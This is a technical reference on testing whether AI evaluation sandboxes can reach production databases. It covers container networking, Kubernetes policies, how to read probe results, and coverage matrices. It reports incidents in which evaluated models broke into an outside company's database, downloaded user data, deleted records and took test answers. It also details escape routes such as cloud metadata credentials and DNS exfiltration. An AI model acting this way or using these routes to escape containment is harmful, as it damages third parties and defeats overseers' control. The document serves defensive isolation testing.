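# Testing whether a sandbox can reach a production database

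## What is a sandbox isolation test meant to establish?

A sandbox isolation test checks whether a program inside a sandbox, a restricted computing environment usually made of one or more containers, can connect to systems outside it. Organisations that evaluate AI models need such tests because many evaluations now involve agents, which are language models that issue commands to a computer, read the output and choose the next command. Nobody can list those commands in advance, so evaluators run them in a sandbox and rely on it to prevent them from reaching production systems, the live systems that hold real data or serve real users.

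A tester runs a program inside the sandbox, has it try to contact an address that should be unreachable, and records the outcome. Each attempt is called an isolation probe. A probe is simple to run, but interpreting its outcome is harder and depends on how evaluators build their sandboxes.

### What a container closes off

A container is a group of ordinary processes with a private view of the machine they run on. On Linux, containers rely mainly on two features of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Namespaces give the group its own process numbers, file-system mounts, users and network interfaces. Control groups, or cgroups, limit the processor time and memory it can use. A container shares the kernel with everything else on the machine, whereas a virtual machine boots its own.

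Running code in a container does not by itself block network access. A container with its own network namespace has its own interface, address and routing table, and the routing table normally includes a route out. According to the *Networking overview* in the documentation for Docker, a widely used container system, containers have networking on by default and can make outgoing connections. If the host machine has internet access, the container does too, unless someone deliberately turns it off, for example by choosing Docker's "none" network driver.

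*OS isolation*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, compares two ways of launching the same Docker container. One gives the container the host's entire file system. The other gives it no network, a read-only file system and fixed limits on memory and processes. Both use the same kernel mechanisms. The slides call a container "a bundle of mechanisms, not a magic security property", and say its security depends on what the job may read, write, connect to and consume.

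That list can change by accident. When the evaluator supplies no Docker configuration, Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), generates one that turns networking off. But as UK AISI's *Sandboxing* warns, a custom configuration replaces the generated one entirely, including the network setting, and the default in Docker Compose (the tool that reads these files) is a network with outbound internet access. So an evaluator who writes a configuration file just to add a second container can give the agent internet access even if the file doesn't mention networking.

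### The runner and the sandbox

The model under evaluation normally runs on its developer's servers, outside the sandbox, and a trusted program called the runner connects the two. The runner sends the model a task, and the model replies with a command. The runner passes the command into the sandbox to be executed and returns the output to the model. This repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit.

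METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, runs Inspect evaluations on a platform called Hawk. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* draws the trust boundary between Hawk's runner and the sandbox, which need very different network access. The runner has open egress (outbound network traffic) and holds the token it needs to call the model. The sandbox has no model key and no address for the model gateway, and its egress is blocked by default.

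Probes therefore have to start inside the sandbox. The runner may have a legitimate connection to an internal database, and whether that connection succeeds doesn't show what the agent can reach. The separation between the runner and the sandbox is also incomplete. In Inspect, a tool's code runs in the main evaluation process, and only the work that the tool explicitly sends to the sandbox runs in the container. UK AISI notes that a custom tool can therefore still fetch web pages when the container has no network access.

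### A small deployment to test

The rest of this reference uses one fictional deployment. An evaluator runs coding and security tasks on a cluster of machines inside its private cloud network. Its parts are these:

| Part | Role | May the agent container contact it? |
|---|---|---|
| Runner | Calls the model, passes commands in, writes scores to the results database | No |
| Agent container | Runs the agent's commands; probes start here | (itself) |
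| Task container | Second container in the sandbox, such as a web server the agent has to repair | Yes |
| Package mirror, 10.20.6.8 | Internal server that fetches software packages from public registries and keeps copies | Yes, to download packages |
| Cloud metadata address, 169.254.169.254 | Gives a cloud machine information about itself, often including credentials | No |
| Results database, 10.20.4.15 port 5432 | PostgreSQL database of scores, transcripts and reference answers | No |
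| Public internet | Everything outside the private network | No |

The sandbox may contact only the destinations on its allowlist, which are the task container and the package mirror. The runner doesn't need to be on the list because it opens the channel into the agent container, and the agent's output comes back along that channel.

The results database is on the same private network as the sandbox because the runner has to write to it. Real platforms have a similar layout. METR's *Architecture* shows Hawk with a runner, separate sandboxes under network policies, and a results warehouse in Aurora PostgreSQL, a database hosted by Amazon. Hawk's runner writes log files to storage, though, and a separate import job turns them into database rows. The mirror also has a real counterpart. OpenAI has described a test environment whose only permitted network use was installing packages through an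 internal proxy and cache.

### What a network policy does

A network policy is a rule, enforced outside the container, that sets which destinations the container may contact. The fictional cluster runs Kubernetes, a system that schedules containers across many machines and groups them into pods, each with its own network address. In this deployment, the agent container and the task container each run alone in their own pod.

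Without an egress policy, a pod can open any outbound connection. Once one or more egress policies select a pod, it can open only the connections that those policies allow. If none of them allows 10.20.4.15 on port 5432, a command in the agent container cannot connect there. This holds even if the agent is the administrator of its own container, because the policies are enforced outside it.

Kubernetes' *Network Policies* uses "isolation" to mean only that "some restrictions apply". A separate network plugin enforces these restrictions, and creating a policy has no effect if the cluster's plugin does not support policies. A pod that starts before the plugin has processed a new policy may run unprotected for a time.

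A second policy can also undo the protection of the first, because Kubernetes permits whatever any applicable policy permits, and its standard policy format has no way to write an explicit denial. Suppose a colleague wants to make sure the agent container can reach the package mirror, and writes a second policy that permits the whole range 10.20.0.0/16, which is every address beginning with 10.20. The results database is in that range, so the container can now reach it unless something on the database's side refuses the connection. Anyone who reads only the first policy will miss this.

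### Three axes of isolation

Network rules are only one part of containment. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes three axes of isolation. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model may use and whether it can execute code at all. Host isolation prevents the model from escaping to or compromising the machine that runs the sandbox. Network isolation controls how the model interacts with external systems, including the internet.

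A test of whether the agent container can reach 10.20.4.15 measures isolation on the network axis, and it can find no connection even when isolation fails on either of the other two axes. On the tooling axis, for example, some model providers offer web search or code execution that runs on their own machines. The sandbox's network rules do not govern those tools, so an agent with provider-run search can read the web even if every probe from its container fails. METR's *Isolation Levels* advises evaluators to treat switching on such a tool as granting network access.

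The host axis matters because the network result depends on it. An ordinary container shares its host machine's kernel, and code that takes over that kernel controls everything running on the machine, usually including whatever applies the network policy. Evaluators who worry about this use a hardened runtime, which adds a second kernel or a small virtual machine as a further boundary between the sandbox and the host. A network test does not check that boundary, so its result holds only if the agent's commands stay in the container.

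### Which production database?

People who ask whether a sandbox can reach "the production database" may mean any of three things, and a test can answer one of these questions without answering the others.

The production database nearest the sandbox is the evaluator's own results store, here the PostgreSQL database at 10.20.4.15. An agent that can write to it can alter its own scores, and one that can only read it may find reference answers for its current task or for tasks that a later model will face. The lecture slides from UT Austin include a simple example of the first harm, in which a student's homework submission rewrites the grader's test file so that every test passes. Agents can also damage infrastructure by accident, which UK AISI described as its main current concern when it released its toolkit in August 2025.

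A sandbox might also reach the organisation's customer data, such as accounts, conversations and billing records. A company that both sells and evaluates a model will hold plenty of this data, and a leak would expose people who have no connection with the evaluation. The usual defence is to keep evaluations separate from customer data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that the evaluations involved ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to the company's sensitive internal systems or customer data.

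That separation did not protect the owners of the third kind of database, which belongs to an outside party and is reachable over the internet. In one incident, Claude models got into an outside company's database holding several hundred rows of production data, using internet access that a misconfiguration had left open. Anthropic later counted four incidents across seven runs. The harms included bulk downloads of user data and deleted records. Leaked test answers can also come from an outside party's database. Models being tested at OpenAI took test solutions from the production database of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

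For the tester, these databases differ in which addresses to try. The results store has one address and one port. Somebody in the organisation can look up the addresses of customer databases, though the evaluation team may have to ask for them. Strangers' databases could be anywhere, so a tester can only try a sample of outside addresses and reason from there. A failed connection to the results store at 10.20.4.15 is no evidence about whether the sandbox can reach the internet, and an evaluator who has tried only that address hasn't tested access to customers' or strangers' databases.

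### The claim under test

Stated exactly, the claim is this: from this sandbox, under this configuration, at this time, these destinations cannot be reached.

"This sandbox" means where the agent's commands run. In the fictional deployment, the agent container and the task container are separate pods, and a policy that selects one doesn't necessarily select the other. If the agent can take control of the task container, which may be the goal of a security exercise, the tester has to make the claim for that container separately.

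"This configuration" covers the container settings, the network policies in force, and the plugin that enforces them. The second policy in the example above, which opened 10.20.0.0/16, would make a true claim false without any change to the sandbox itself. The claim includes "at this time" because policies can change in this way, and because a pod can start before its policy takes effect, so a probe from a sandbox that has been up for ten minutes does not show what the sandbox could reach in its first few seconds.

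"These destinations" has to be a written list. For the fictional deployment, it would include 10.20.4.15 on port 5432, the metadata address, and selected addresses on the public internet. "The internal network" is too vague to test because it doesn't define a finite set of probes.

A destination is reachable if the sandbox can exchange data with it, whether or not it then accepts a login. Suppose a probe connects to PostgreSQL, which rejects its password. The probe has read no data, but the isolation requirement has failed because only a password now protects the scores from the agent. Anthropic's account of the 2026 incidents lists weak passwords among the basic weaknesses that Claude exploited.

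Evidence that a sandbox cannot reach a production database does not show that the sandbox is secure, which is a much larger claim. In an experiment at UK AISI, researchers had an agent called OpenClaw find out what it could about its own surroundings. They had initially closed all external network access, apart from internal proxies that let the agent call language models. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred its operator's full name, and worked out a detailed picture of part of the institute's cloud infrastructure. Some of this came from domain names in the network configuration and security certificates, which the agent could read from inside the sandbox. Reading them required no forbidden connection, so the sandbox would have passed a perfectly accurate isolation test.

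A list of closed destinations also doesn't cover permitted connections. The agent container is allowed to contact the package mirror, and the list doesn't show what the agent sends there or what the mirror might fetch on its behalf. METR says of its own platform that network isolation limits where an agent can go but doesn't control the actions it takes. For sensitive runs, METR recommends adding a human reviewer who can approve or reject the agent's tool calls while it works.

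## What does a single connection attempt show?

The fictional deployment's list of closed destinations includes the results database, at 10.20.4.15 on port 5432. A probe of the database from the agent container can pass through six stages. It looks up the database's name, finds a route, opens a connection, asks PostgreSQL for encryption, tries to log in and sends a query. The probe can stop at any stage, and what the tester learns depends on which one. Many misreadings come from sorting outcomes into "connected" and "error", because some errors are replies from the database.

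### Looking up the name

Suppose the runner's configuration lists the database as results-db.internal. To connect to a host by name, a program first queries a DNS server, which translates the name into an address. The correct address here is 10.20.4.15.

A failed lookup shows very little about whether the sandbox can reach the database, because an agent that knows or guesses the address doesn't need the name. The lookup may have failed because the tester mistyped the name or because a policy blocked it. Cilium, a network plugin for Kubernetes that can filter lookups as well as connections, answers a denied lookup with the DNS code REFUSED. In an example from Cilium's *Standalone DNS Proxy (alpha)*, a test pod can look up cilium.io but gets REFUSED for example.com, which its DNS rules don't include. A name that doesn't exist produces NXDOMAIN instead, so a probe should record which code it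 received. Neither code shows whether a packet sent straight to 10.20.4.15 would arrive, so the tester has to try the address as well as the name.

A successful lookup shows only that a DNS server answered. *Per-Identity Egress Allowlisting with Cilium FQDN Policy*, from the Kubernetes project Agent Sandbox, which is for running agents, demonstrates this with two sandboxes, only one of which is allowed to contact github.com. Both can look up the name, but when the sandbox without permission tries to connect, the connection never opens.

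### Finding a route

The kernel now checks the container's routing table for a route to 10.20.4.15. If it finds none, it sends no packet, and the program immediately gets an error such as "network is unreachable". This happens when an evaluator turns off networking in Docker, which, as METR notes, removes the container's network interface entirely.

The agent container in the fictional deployment has to contact the package mirror, so it has an interface and a route. Its probes will normally get past this stage regardless of the network policy.

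Ping, a common first network test, is a poor choice here because it uses a different protocol from the TCP connections that PostgreSQL accepts, and a sandbox may treat the two differently. In some sandboxes on Hawk, METR's evaluation platform, a ping fails at once with "Operation not permitted" while TCP connections leave through a proxy, a program that makes connections on the sandbox's behalf. A failed ping there doesn't show whether the sandbox can reach the database on port 5432.

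### Opening a TCP connection

*RFC 9293*, the IETF's current TCP standard, describes the three-part handshake that begins a TCP connection. The client sends a packet called a SYN, the other end replies with a SYN-ACK, and the client acknowledges the reply with an ACK. The connection can then carry data in both directions.

A probe can report "connection refused" even when the path to the database is open. Under the TCP standard, a host that receives a SYN for a port where no program is listening answers with a reset, which the client reports as a refusal. Suppose the tester runs the probe while PostgreSQL is down for an upgrade. The SYN leaves the sandbox, crosses the private network and reaches 10.20.4.15, whose kernel sends back a reset. The tester sees "connection refused" and records a pass, even though the reset shows that packets travel in both directions between the sandbox and the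 database's host. Once PostgreSQL is running again, the agent can connect to it.

A firewall can also refuse a connection by sending a reset, in which case the path may be closed. The reset normally carries the database's address whether it came from the firewall or the database's host, so the error message in the sandbox is the same. To find out which machine sent it, the tester needs evidence from outside the sandbox, such as the firewall's log or a recording of the packets that arrived at the database's host.

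A timeout is harder to interpret because the probe received no reply. The policy may have dropped the SYN, the host may be switched off, the reply may have been lost, or the probe may have given up too early. The TCP standard requires implementations to be able to keep resending a SYN for at least three minutes, though an application may stop sooner. A probe with a one-second limit could record a slow path as a closed one.

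The Agent Sandbox demonstration shows how to narrow down why a connection failed. An attempt to copy a GitHub repository from inside the blocked sandbox times out. Cilium's flow log, kept outside the sandbox, records the dropped packets and which sandbox sent them. The same command succeeds after a new policy permits the connection. Together, the log and the second attempt give good evidence that the original policy caused the timeout, which the timeout alone could not.

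A completed handshake shows that something accepted the connection. In a simple network, that is the database's host, but in many sandboxes it is a proxy, which causes most of the problems described below.

### What PostgreSQL sends back

A PostgreSQL client often begins by asking whether the server can encrypt the session. According to PostgreSQL's *Message Flow*, the server answers with a single byte, S if it is willing and N if it isn't. N means only that the server won't use that kind of encryption, and the client may continue without it. A probe that records N as an error therefore produces a false pass, meaning it reports an open path as closed.

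Either byte from the database means that the sandbox has exchanged data with it, so the sandbox has already failed the isolation requirement. The tester can stop the probe here. Going further would show how serious the failure is, but it would require attempting a login or running a command on a production system.

If the probe continues, it sends a startup message containing a user name and a database name. The server may request a password or reject the attempt outright. It may also accept the attempt without requesting anything, because some PostgreSQL authentication methods need no response from the client.

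If the sandbox can reach the database, a tester without a valid password should expect a rejected login, and that rejection means the isolation test failed. PostgreSQL's *Authentication Problems* explains that a wrong-password error means "that you contacted the server". Another error states that the server's configuration has no entry for the client, and includes the client's address. The server can report that address only because the connection arrived. A tester who counts a rejected login as a pass will wrongly attribute the rejection to the network policy instead of the password check.

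After a successful login, the probe can send a query that reads no stored data, such as SELECT 1. PostgreSQL returns a description of the columns, a row containing the number 1 and a message that the command is complete. This reply shows that the sandbox can run commands on the server with that account's permissions. An error reply would also show that the query reached the server.

Even a successful query doesn't identify the server. Every PostgreSQL server returns the same result for SELECT 1, including one that the task container might run as part of an exercise. If a forwarding rule sent the probe to that server, the sandbox has reached a permitted service, and reporting access to production would be a false alarm.

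The table gives the reading of each outcome for the results database.

| Outcome | What it establishes | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Name not found | The lookup failed; the path to the address is untested | Inconclusive; try the address |
| Timeout | No reply arrived within the limit | Blocked if outside evidence shows that the policy stopped a working probe; otherwise inconclusive |
| Refused | A firewall, a proxy or the database's host rejected the attempt | Reached if the host sent the reset; blocked if the sandbox's firewall did; inconclusive until the tester knows |
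| Reset after opening | Something accepted the connection and then dropped it | Inconclusive until the tester knows what accepted it and why it ended |
| Encrypted session opened | Something completed an encryption handshake | Reached if the database's own certificate verifies; otherwise inconclusive |
| Login rejected | A PostgreSQL server received the login attempt and answered | Reached, once the tester has confirmed which server |
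| Query answered | The sandbox can run commands on a PostgreSQL server | Reached, with the same check; more serious than a rejected login |

### Connections that a proxy accepts

Some sandboxes on Hawk have no network card, and a proxy carries their traffic. According to METR, when an evaluator gives such a sandbox access to the whole internet or to a range of addresses, a program's connection is accepted before the proxy has contacted the destination. If the destination then refuses or doesn't answer, the connection is reset. METR warns that "a port scan sees every port open". A port scan tries many ports and normally counts each completed handshake as an open port, so here it would report services that don't exist.

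Name lookups in these sandboxes are equally uninformative. The sandbox gets a stand-in address from a reserved range, 198.19.128.0/17, whether or not the host exists, and never receives the real address. Looking up a misspelled name will therefore still return a plausible address.

Connections between containers in the same sandbox can behave this way too. If the containers have no network card, a connection to a port with no listener opens and then resets. METR therefore advises checking whether a neighbouring service has started by sending "a request it answers". Kubernetes can check a service's health by opening a TCP connection to it, but Hawk removes those checks on two of its network types because, as METR explains, they would always pass.

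This problem also occurs outside AI evaluation. Istio, a system that places a proxy beside each service in a cluster, redirects incoming traffic into that proxy. According to Istio, all TCP ports then appear open, and an ordinary TCP health check succeeds whenever the proxy is running, even if the service has crashed. Istio works around this by rewriting the check. In the forum post *Getting false tcp connection from withing container*, a user described the same symptom for outgoing connections. The connection tool telnet reported "connected" for every address and port the user tried.

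Izhikevich, Teixeira and Durumeric (2023), in *LZR*, scanned samples of public internet addresses in 2019 and found that 28% of the services that answered a SYN did not go on to exchange any application data. Some closed the connection immediately, and others accepted it but never allowed the client to send anything. One cause was equipment that protects a server from floods of connection attempts by completing the handshake on its behalf and contacting the server only afterwards. If the server refuses, the equipment drops the client's connection.

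On port 27017, MongoDB's usual port, the researchers' tool could discard 80% of the machines that answered a SYN and still find 99.6% of the MongoDB services. These figures reflect protections for internet-facing servers, so they don't predict the error rate in a private cluster. But they show that counting accepted connections can badly overstate the number of databases, even outside a sandbox.

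An encrypted connection doesn't by itself show what the sandbox has connected to. By default, the filtering proxy in Docker's experimental agent sandboxes ends each encrypted web connection itself and opens another to the destination. It presents certificates from its own certificate authority, which the sandbox trusts. A program in the sandbox can therefore accept the certificate as valid and set up a working encrypted session with the proxy instead of the destination. The tester has to check which authority issued the certificate, as well as whether the program accepted it.

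### Probes that miss an open path

A proxy that accepts every connection makes a sandbox look more open than it is. Proxies can also cause the opposite error, which is worse for a security test because it produces a false pass.

When a Hawk sandbox may contact only named websites, its programs usually have to send their requests through a proxy, whose address Hawk places in environment variables. According to METR, a program that ignores those variables, such as a Java client or the remote-login program ssh, cannot reach any of the named sites. Suppose someone adds a site to the allowlist by mistake, and the tester probes it with a Java program. The probe reports the site as closed, but an agent can reach it with curl, a common download tool that uses the proxy settings.

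Small details of a probe can matter as much as the choice of program. In Hawk's sandboxes without a network card, closing one direction of a connection also closes the other, so a tool that closes its sending side before the reply arrives receives nothing. A program that refuses to connect to reserved addresses as a safety precaution will not try any host there, because every lookup returns a stand-in address from a reserved range. A carelessly written script may record that refusal as a closed path.

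A large scan can itself cause refusals. The proxy for these sandboxes tracks up to 8,192 destinations at a time and refuses new ones when that list is full. Each destination stays on the list for about five seconds after its last new connection, or longer for some names. The proxy also limits how many connections one pod may hold open. A tester who scans tens of thousands of ports quickly may therefore be measuring the proxy's capacity. A slower scan or a short list of chosen destinations would avoid this. The tester should also use the programs an agent would use, since an agent whose Java client fails can try curl.

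### When stronger isolation looks weaker

A similar mistake is possible on the host axis, when testing whether code can escape to the machine beneath the sandbox. gVisor is a hardened runtime that uses an ordinary program as a second kernel to handle the sandbox's requests, so they don't go directly to the host's kernel. METR warns that gVisor "can look less isolated if you measure it naively".

In METR's examples, a program inside gVisor can create a new user namespace, which a locked-down ordinary container may forbid. It can also write to a special file that, on a normal Linux machine, sends emergency commands to the kernel. If it checks whether seccomp, a Linux filter on requests to the kernel, is active, it reads 0, which means off. A checklist that awards a point for each locked interface would rank gVisor below the ordinary container.

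That ranking would be wrong, because these interfaces belong to gVisor's own kernel. Writing to the special file never affects the host, and the new namespace exists only inside gVisor. The seccomp filter that matters applies to gVisor itself, from outside, where the program in the sandbox can't see it. METR advises scoring escape attempts by whether the agent reached the host, regardless of which interfaces it can see.

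### A reply only the destination could give

The misleading signals above all arise because a local kernel, DNS server, firewall or proxy can complete a handshake, return an address or send an error without contacting the destination. The tester should therefore look for a reply that only the real destination could give, and confirm the contact from the destination's side.

One way to do this is with a one-time token. The tester runs a small server at a location that the sandbox should be unable to reach. For the public internet, this can be a rented machine outside the organisation. For the results database, it can be a test server on the same part of the private network, listening on the same port and behind the same rules. (Which locations to choose is a question about coverage, and the next section deals with it.)

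The probe generates a random identifier and sends it to the server. The server creates a fresh token, writes the identifier, the token and the time to its log, and returns the token. Afterwards, the tester, working outside the sandbox, compares the probe's output with the server's log.

The identifier connects a log entry to a particular probe, which the sender's network address often can't do. On Hawk's Kubernetes platform, for example, the whole deployment shares one public address when connecting to outside servers, so an entry with that address could have come from a different sandbox or from the runner.

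The server has to create the token because a service that echoes its input could return the identifier. The token has to be new each time because a proxy or package mirror might have cached an earlier reply. The server can also sign its tokens with a key that never enters the sandbox, so the tester can recognise a genuine one even if the log entry is missing.

A request may reach the server even if no reply returns, perhaps because the probe crashed or a proxy closed the connection too early. Inside the sandbox, this looks like an ordinary failure. But the log entry for the request shows that data got out, so the tester should record the destination as reached.

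The rules for the test server's address could differ from the rules for 10.20.4.15, so the tester may want to probe the real database as well. This doesn't require a valid PostgreSQL account, because the probe can send a random string as the user name in its startup message. If the database rejects the login, its error message will normally include that string, which should also appear in the server's log. The PostgreSQL documentation recommends checking the log when the reason for a failed login is unclear, since it may hold more detail than the client received. The tester should agree the probe with whoever runs the database, as it will leave failed logins in a production log.

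### Reached, blocked or inconclusive

Software that checks connections already distinguishes more outcomes than success and failure. PostgreSQL includes a program called pg_isready that checks whether a server is accepting connections, without needing correct login details. Its manual page, *PG_ISREADY(1)*, lists four exit codes, the numbers a program returns when it finishes: 0 if the server is accepting connections, 1 if it is rejecting them, 2 if nothing answered, and 3 if the program made no attempt, for example because its settings were invalid.

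Of the three nonzero exit codes, only code 2 could mean that the connection was blocked, and a server that is switched off also produces it. Code 1 means that a server replied, and code 3 means that no test took place. Scripts conventionally treat every nonzero code as failure, so a tester who follows that convention and reads "failure" as "isolated" would count all three as passes.

A connection tester from the Kubernetes project, documented at pkg.go.dev (2025), sorts failures in more detail. It separates timeouts, refusals and failed lookups from other network errors, and has another category for errors that have nothing to do with the network, such as a badly written command. These labels help the tester investigate, but they describe what the program saw. An isolation test has to turn that into a statement about the path, and for that it needs three values:

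```
probe(destination):
    id = new random string
    outcome = from inside the sandbox, send id to destination
              and wait up to T seconds for a reply

    # the remaining steps run outside the sandbox
    if the destination's log contains id:
        return REACHED
    if outcome contains a genuine reply from the destination:
        return REACHED
    if a packet recording shows that its host answered:
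        return REACHED

    if the control succeeded
       and outside evidence shows that the policy stopped this attempt:
        return BLOCKED

    return INCONCLUSIVE
```

A genuine reply here means a valid token from the test server or, for the real database, a PostgreSQL response that the tester has traced to that database. The packet recording provides the evidence in the earlier case, where the database's own host refused the connection. PostgreSQL never received that attempt, but the host's reply crossed a boundary that the policy should have closed, so the result is "reached".

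A "blocked" result has the strictest conditions, which include a control and evidence from outside the sandbox. The control is the same kind of probe sent along a path known to be open, to show that the probe and the test server were working. The outside evidence might be the network plugin's log entry for this attempt. Without such a log, the tester can record packets at the test server and show that the control's packets arrived and the sandbox's did not. If the container has no network interface, there will be no packet to log, but the tester can confirm from outside the container that the interface is missing.

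Everything else is inconclusive, including a probe that never started and a connection that opened and then reset for an unknown reason. METR describes the log of Hawk's proxy as "best effort", so it can lose records, and the log records refused requests only up to a limit. An entry is good evidence that the proxy handled a request, but a missing entry doesn't prove that the sandbox sent nothing.

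## Which routes does a test have to cover?

A probe tests one path, but an agent can try any address and port, possibly from more than one container. A coverage matrix lists the combinations of container, address and port so the tester can see which ones are still untested.

### Building the matrix

Each check in the matrix has four parts: the container where the probe starts, the destination, the port and protocol, and the address family. The address family is IPv4, with addresses like 10.20.4.15, or the newer IPv6, with longer addresses. A machine can have both kinds of address, and a rule for one doesn't cover the other.

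The fictional deployment has two containers where the agent's commands might run, the agent container and the task container. A first version of its matrix has eight destinations:

| Destination | Usual port | Expected from the agent container |
|---|---|---|
| Test server on the public internet | TCP 443 | Closed |
| DNS server | UDP 53 | Closed, unless the evaluator permits lookups |
| Results database, 10.20.4.15 | TCP 5432 | Closed |
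| Cloud metadata address | TCP 80 | Closed |
| Cluster's control interface | TCP 443 | Closed |
| Container in another sample's sandbox | Whichever its test server uses | Closed |
| Sibling container in the same sandbox | TCP 80 | Open |
| Package mirror, 10.20.6.8 | TCP 443 | Open |

A sample is one attempt at one task, and each sample has its own sandbox. For each destination, the tester tries three combinations of port and protocol, normally the usual port, another TCP port and a UDP port. UDP sends packets without a handshake, so those checks depend heavily on the log at the receiving end. The count is then:

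2 containers × 8 destinations × 3 ports × 2 address families = 96 checks

Each extra destination adds 12 checks, and each extra container adds 48. If the cluster uses only IPv4, half of the 96 checks have no address to try. Before dropping those checks, the tester should confirm that the containers have no IPv6 route out.

A common shortcut is to try one public website from the agent container, which is only one of the 96 checks. If a colleague has added the policy described earlier, which permits all of 10.20.0.0/16, the website is still blocked and the test passes, but the agent can connect to the results database. Testing only the database is also insufficient, because it would miss a misconfiguration that gives the agent internet access.

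### Connectivity grids in Kubernetes

The Kubernetes project once relied on spot checks like these to test whether network plugins enforce policies correctly. *KEP-1611* (2020), the proposal to replace them, describes a suite of 25 tests that could take an hour to run. None of the tests checked all the obvious paths both before and after applying a policy.

One test was supposed to confirm that a server accepts traffic only from a different namespace. (A Kubernetes namespace is a named division of the cluster, unrelated to the Linux feature of the same name.) A plugin that wrongly allowed all traffic between namespaces would have passed, because the test never tried the other paths that should have been closed.

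The replacement uses nine pods, three in each of three namespaces. Every pod tries to connect to every pod, including itself, which gives 81 results. The first run is the control. No policy exists yet, so all 81 connections should succeed. The test then applies a policy or makes some other change, repeats the 81 checks, and compares each result with its expected value. The proposal's prototype completed 81 checks within 30 seconds by running them from pods that were already up. The old method took about as long to run one test with at most five checks.

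Kubernetes' *Defining Network Policy Conformance for Container Network Interface (CNI) providers* (2021) describes a bug that the grid exposed in the OVN Kubernetes plugin. All 81 connections should have been open, but the 27 that started in one namespace failed because the plugin was still blocking traffic after the test had deleted its earlier policies. In a sandbox test, a bug like this would make every forbidden destination look closed for a reason unrelated to the sandbox's policy, and those paths could open as soon as somebody fixed the plugin. A full control run guards against mistaking such a failure for isolation.

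A later tool, Cyclonus, generates policies automatically and checks each pair of pods over TCP and UDP on several ports. A sample run has 112 test cases, and the project reported finding "nuances and issues" in almost every plugin it had tested by then. Kubernetes also notes that the possible combinations are technically infinite, so even a large matrix covers only some of them.

These grids test whether the plugin enforces a policy, but an evaluator also needs to test whether the policy blocks the right connections. A plugin that correctly enforced the colleague's over-broad policy would pass every Kubernetes test. The 81-check grid also covers only pods, not databases, metadata services or public websites. An evaluator can copy the method of doing a control run and setting an expected result for every path, but has to choose the destinations.

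### Why each destination needs its own checks

The tester needs to try the public test server by both name and IP address, because some controls act on names and others on addresses. A block on DNS lookups stops only connections made by name, and a proxy may carry requests for the name even when direct connections fail.

**DNS.** A Kubernetes policy that denies all egress also blocks DNS, so evaluators often add a rule to permit lookups. When a DNS server receives a query for a name it has no record of, it normally queries other servers, eventually including the one that the domain's owner runs. Text placed in the name can therefore leave the private network even if the sandbox has no other internet access. To check, the tester can look up a new random name in a domain they own from the sandbox, then search that domain's DNS log for it.

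**The database and its subnet.** The results database may have more than one address, copies or backups of it may run nearby, and someone may later move it. Trying to reach a test server in the same subnet (block of neighbouring addresses) from the sandbox shows whether the policy protects the whole block or only 10.20.4.15.

Kubernetes can also give the database a second address inside the cluster, through a Service. The cluster rewrites connections to this address so that they go to the real one. According to the Kubernetes documentation, rules based on address ranges may or may not apply to these connections, depending on the network plugin and the cloud provider. If the runner contacts the database through a Service, the tester should probe the Service's address too. Adding this address, the public server's name and the subnet test server raises the total from 96 checks to 132.

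**Cloud metadata.** On Amazon's cloud, AWS, the metadata service provides credentials that let software act with the machine's cloud permissions, as AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata* explains. An agent that obtained these credentials might be able to read a database backup from cloud storage without connecting to the database. This path can be open by default. On Microsoft's managed Kubernetes service, every pod can contact the metadata service unless access is blocked, and Microsoft's *Block pod access to the Azure Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) endpoint (preview)* describes blocking it as an optional preview feature.

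A test has to cover both IPv4 and IPv6, since the EC2 instance metadata service can be reached over either. AWS's *Access instance metadata for an EC2 instance* lists its addresses as 169.254.169.254 and, on machines where IPv6 access is enabled, fd00:ec2::254. A rule that excludes only the first address does not cover the second. Amazon's private DNS server also has an IPv6 address, according to AWS's *IPv6 endpoints are now available for the Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service* (2021).

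A metadata probe can time out even when no policy blocks it. AWS limits how many network hops the metadata service's reply may take, and a container can count as an extra hop. AWS suggests raising the limit from 1 to 2 when this breaks software in containers, so a path that looks closed may open when someone raises the limit.

A test has to cover **the cluster's control interface**, the Kubernetes API, which administrators and runners use to start pods, run commands in them and change network policies. Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project, withholds the token that a pod would need to log in. That is a useful second defence, but an "unauthorised" response to a probe still means that the sandbox can reach the API.

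A test also has to cover the machine the sandbox runs on. Standard Kubernetes network policies always allow traffic between a pod and its host machine, so they can't stop the pod from reaching a service that listens on that machine's own address.

**Other samples.** If one agent can contact another's sandbox, they can share answers or interfere with each other's work. The tester has to start a second sandbox with a test server in it, because a probe of an unused address would time out even if the route were open. The second sandbox should run first on the same machine and then on a different one. The *KEP-1611* proposal explains that packets meet the filtering rules at different points depending on where the two pods are. Kubernetes' *Conformance* describes the project's current test suite, which requires a cluster with several machines because some of its tests cover traffic between them.

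**Sibling containers.** The agent container is supposed to reach the task container, so testing that connection is a useful positive control (a probe of a path known to be open). It doesn't show what the task container can reach. An agent that takes over the task container can use all of its connections, so half the tests in the matrix start from that container.

Ping is also worth checking separately, although it is a poor way to test a database port. Kubernetes guarantees only that a deny-all policy blocks TCP, UDP and SCTP (a less common protocol). Whether the policy also blocks ping depends on the network plugin.

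### Testing Hawk's rules

Hawk's network rules are unusually detailed, so they are a good example of how to turn written rules into checks. With no configuration, a sandbox on Hawk's Kubernetes system can contact only the cluster's DNS server and its own sibling containers. An individual task's configuration can allow access to more destinations at the "standard" isolation level, but only the whole evaluation set's configuration can do so at the "strict" level.

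| Hawk's rule | Check | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Deny by default | Public test server, from a sandbox with no network settings | Closed |
| Main private subnet blocked | Test server in that subnet, from a sandbox with internet access | Closed |
| Metadata addresses blocked | 169.254.169.254 and 169.254.170.23, from the same sandbox | Closed |
| Samples separated | Test server in a second sample's sandbox | Closed |
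| Internet access granted per sandbox | Public test server, from every container, after one container's settings request access | Open, except from containers with networking turned off |
| Named hosts only, at strict | An allowed host; a subdomain of it; the same host on another port | Open; closed; closed |

A sandbox with internet access is the better place to test the blocks on the private subnet and the metadata addresses. METR says that these blocks hold regardless of what the task's configuration permits. In a sandbox without internet access, the default denial would stop the probe even if the blocks were missing. The subnet rule covers the main subnet of the private cloud network, so an evaluator whose database is elsewhere should probe its actual address.

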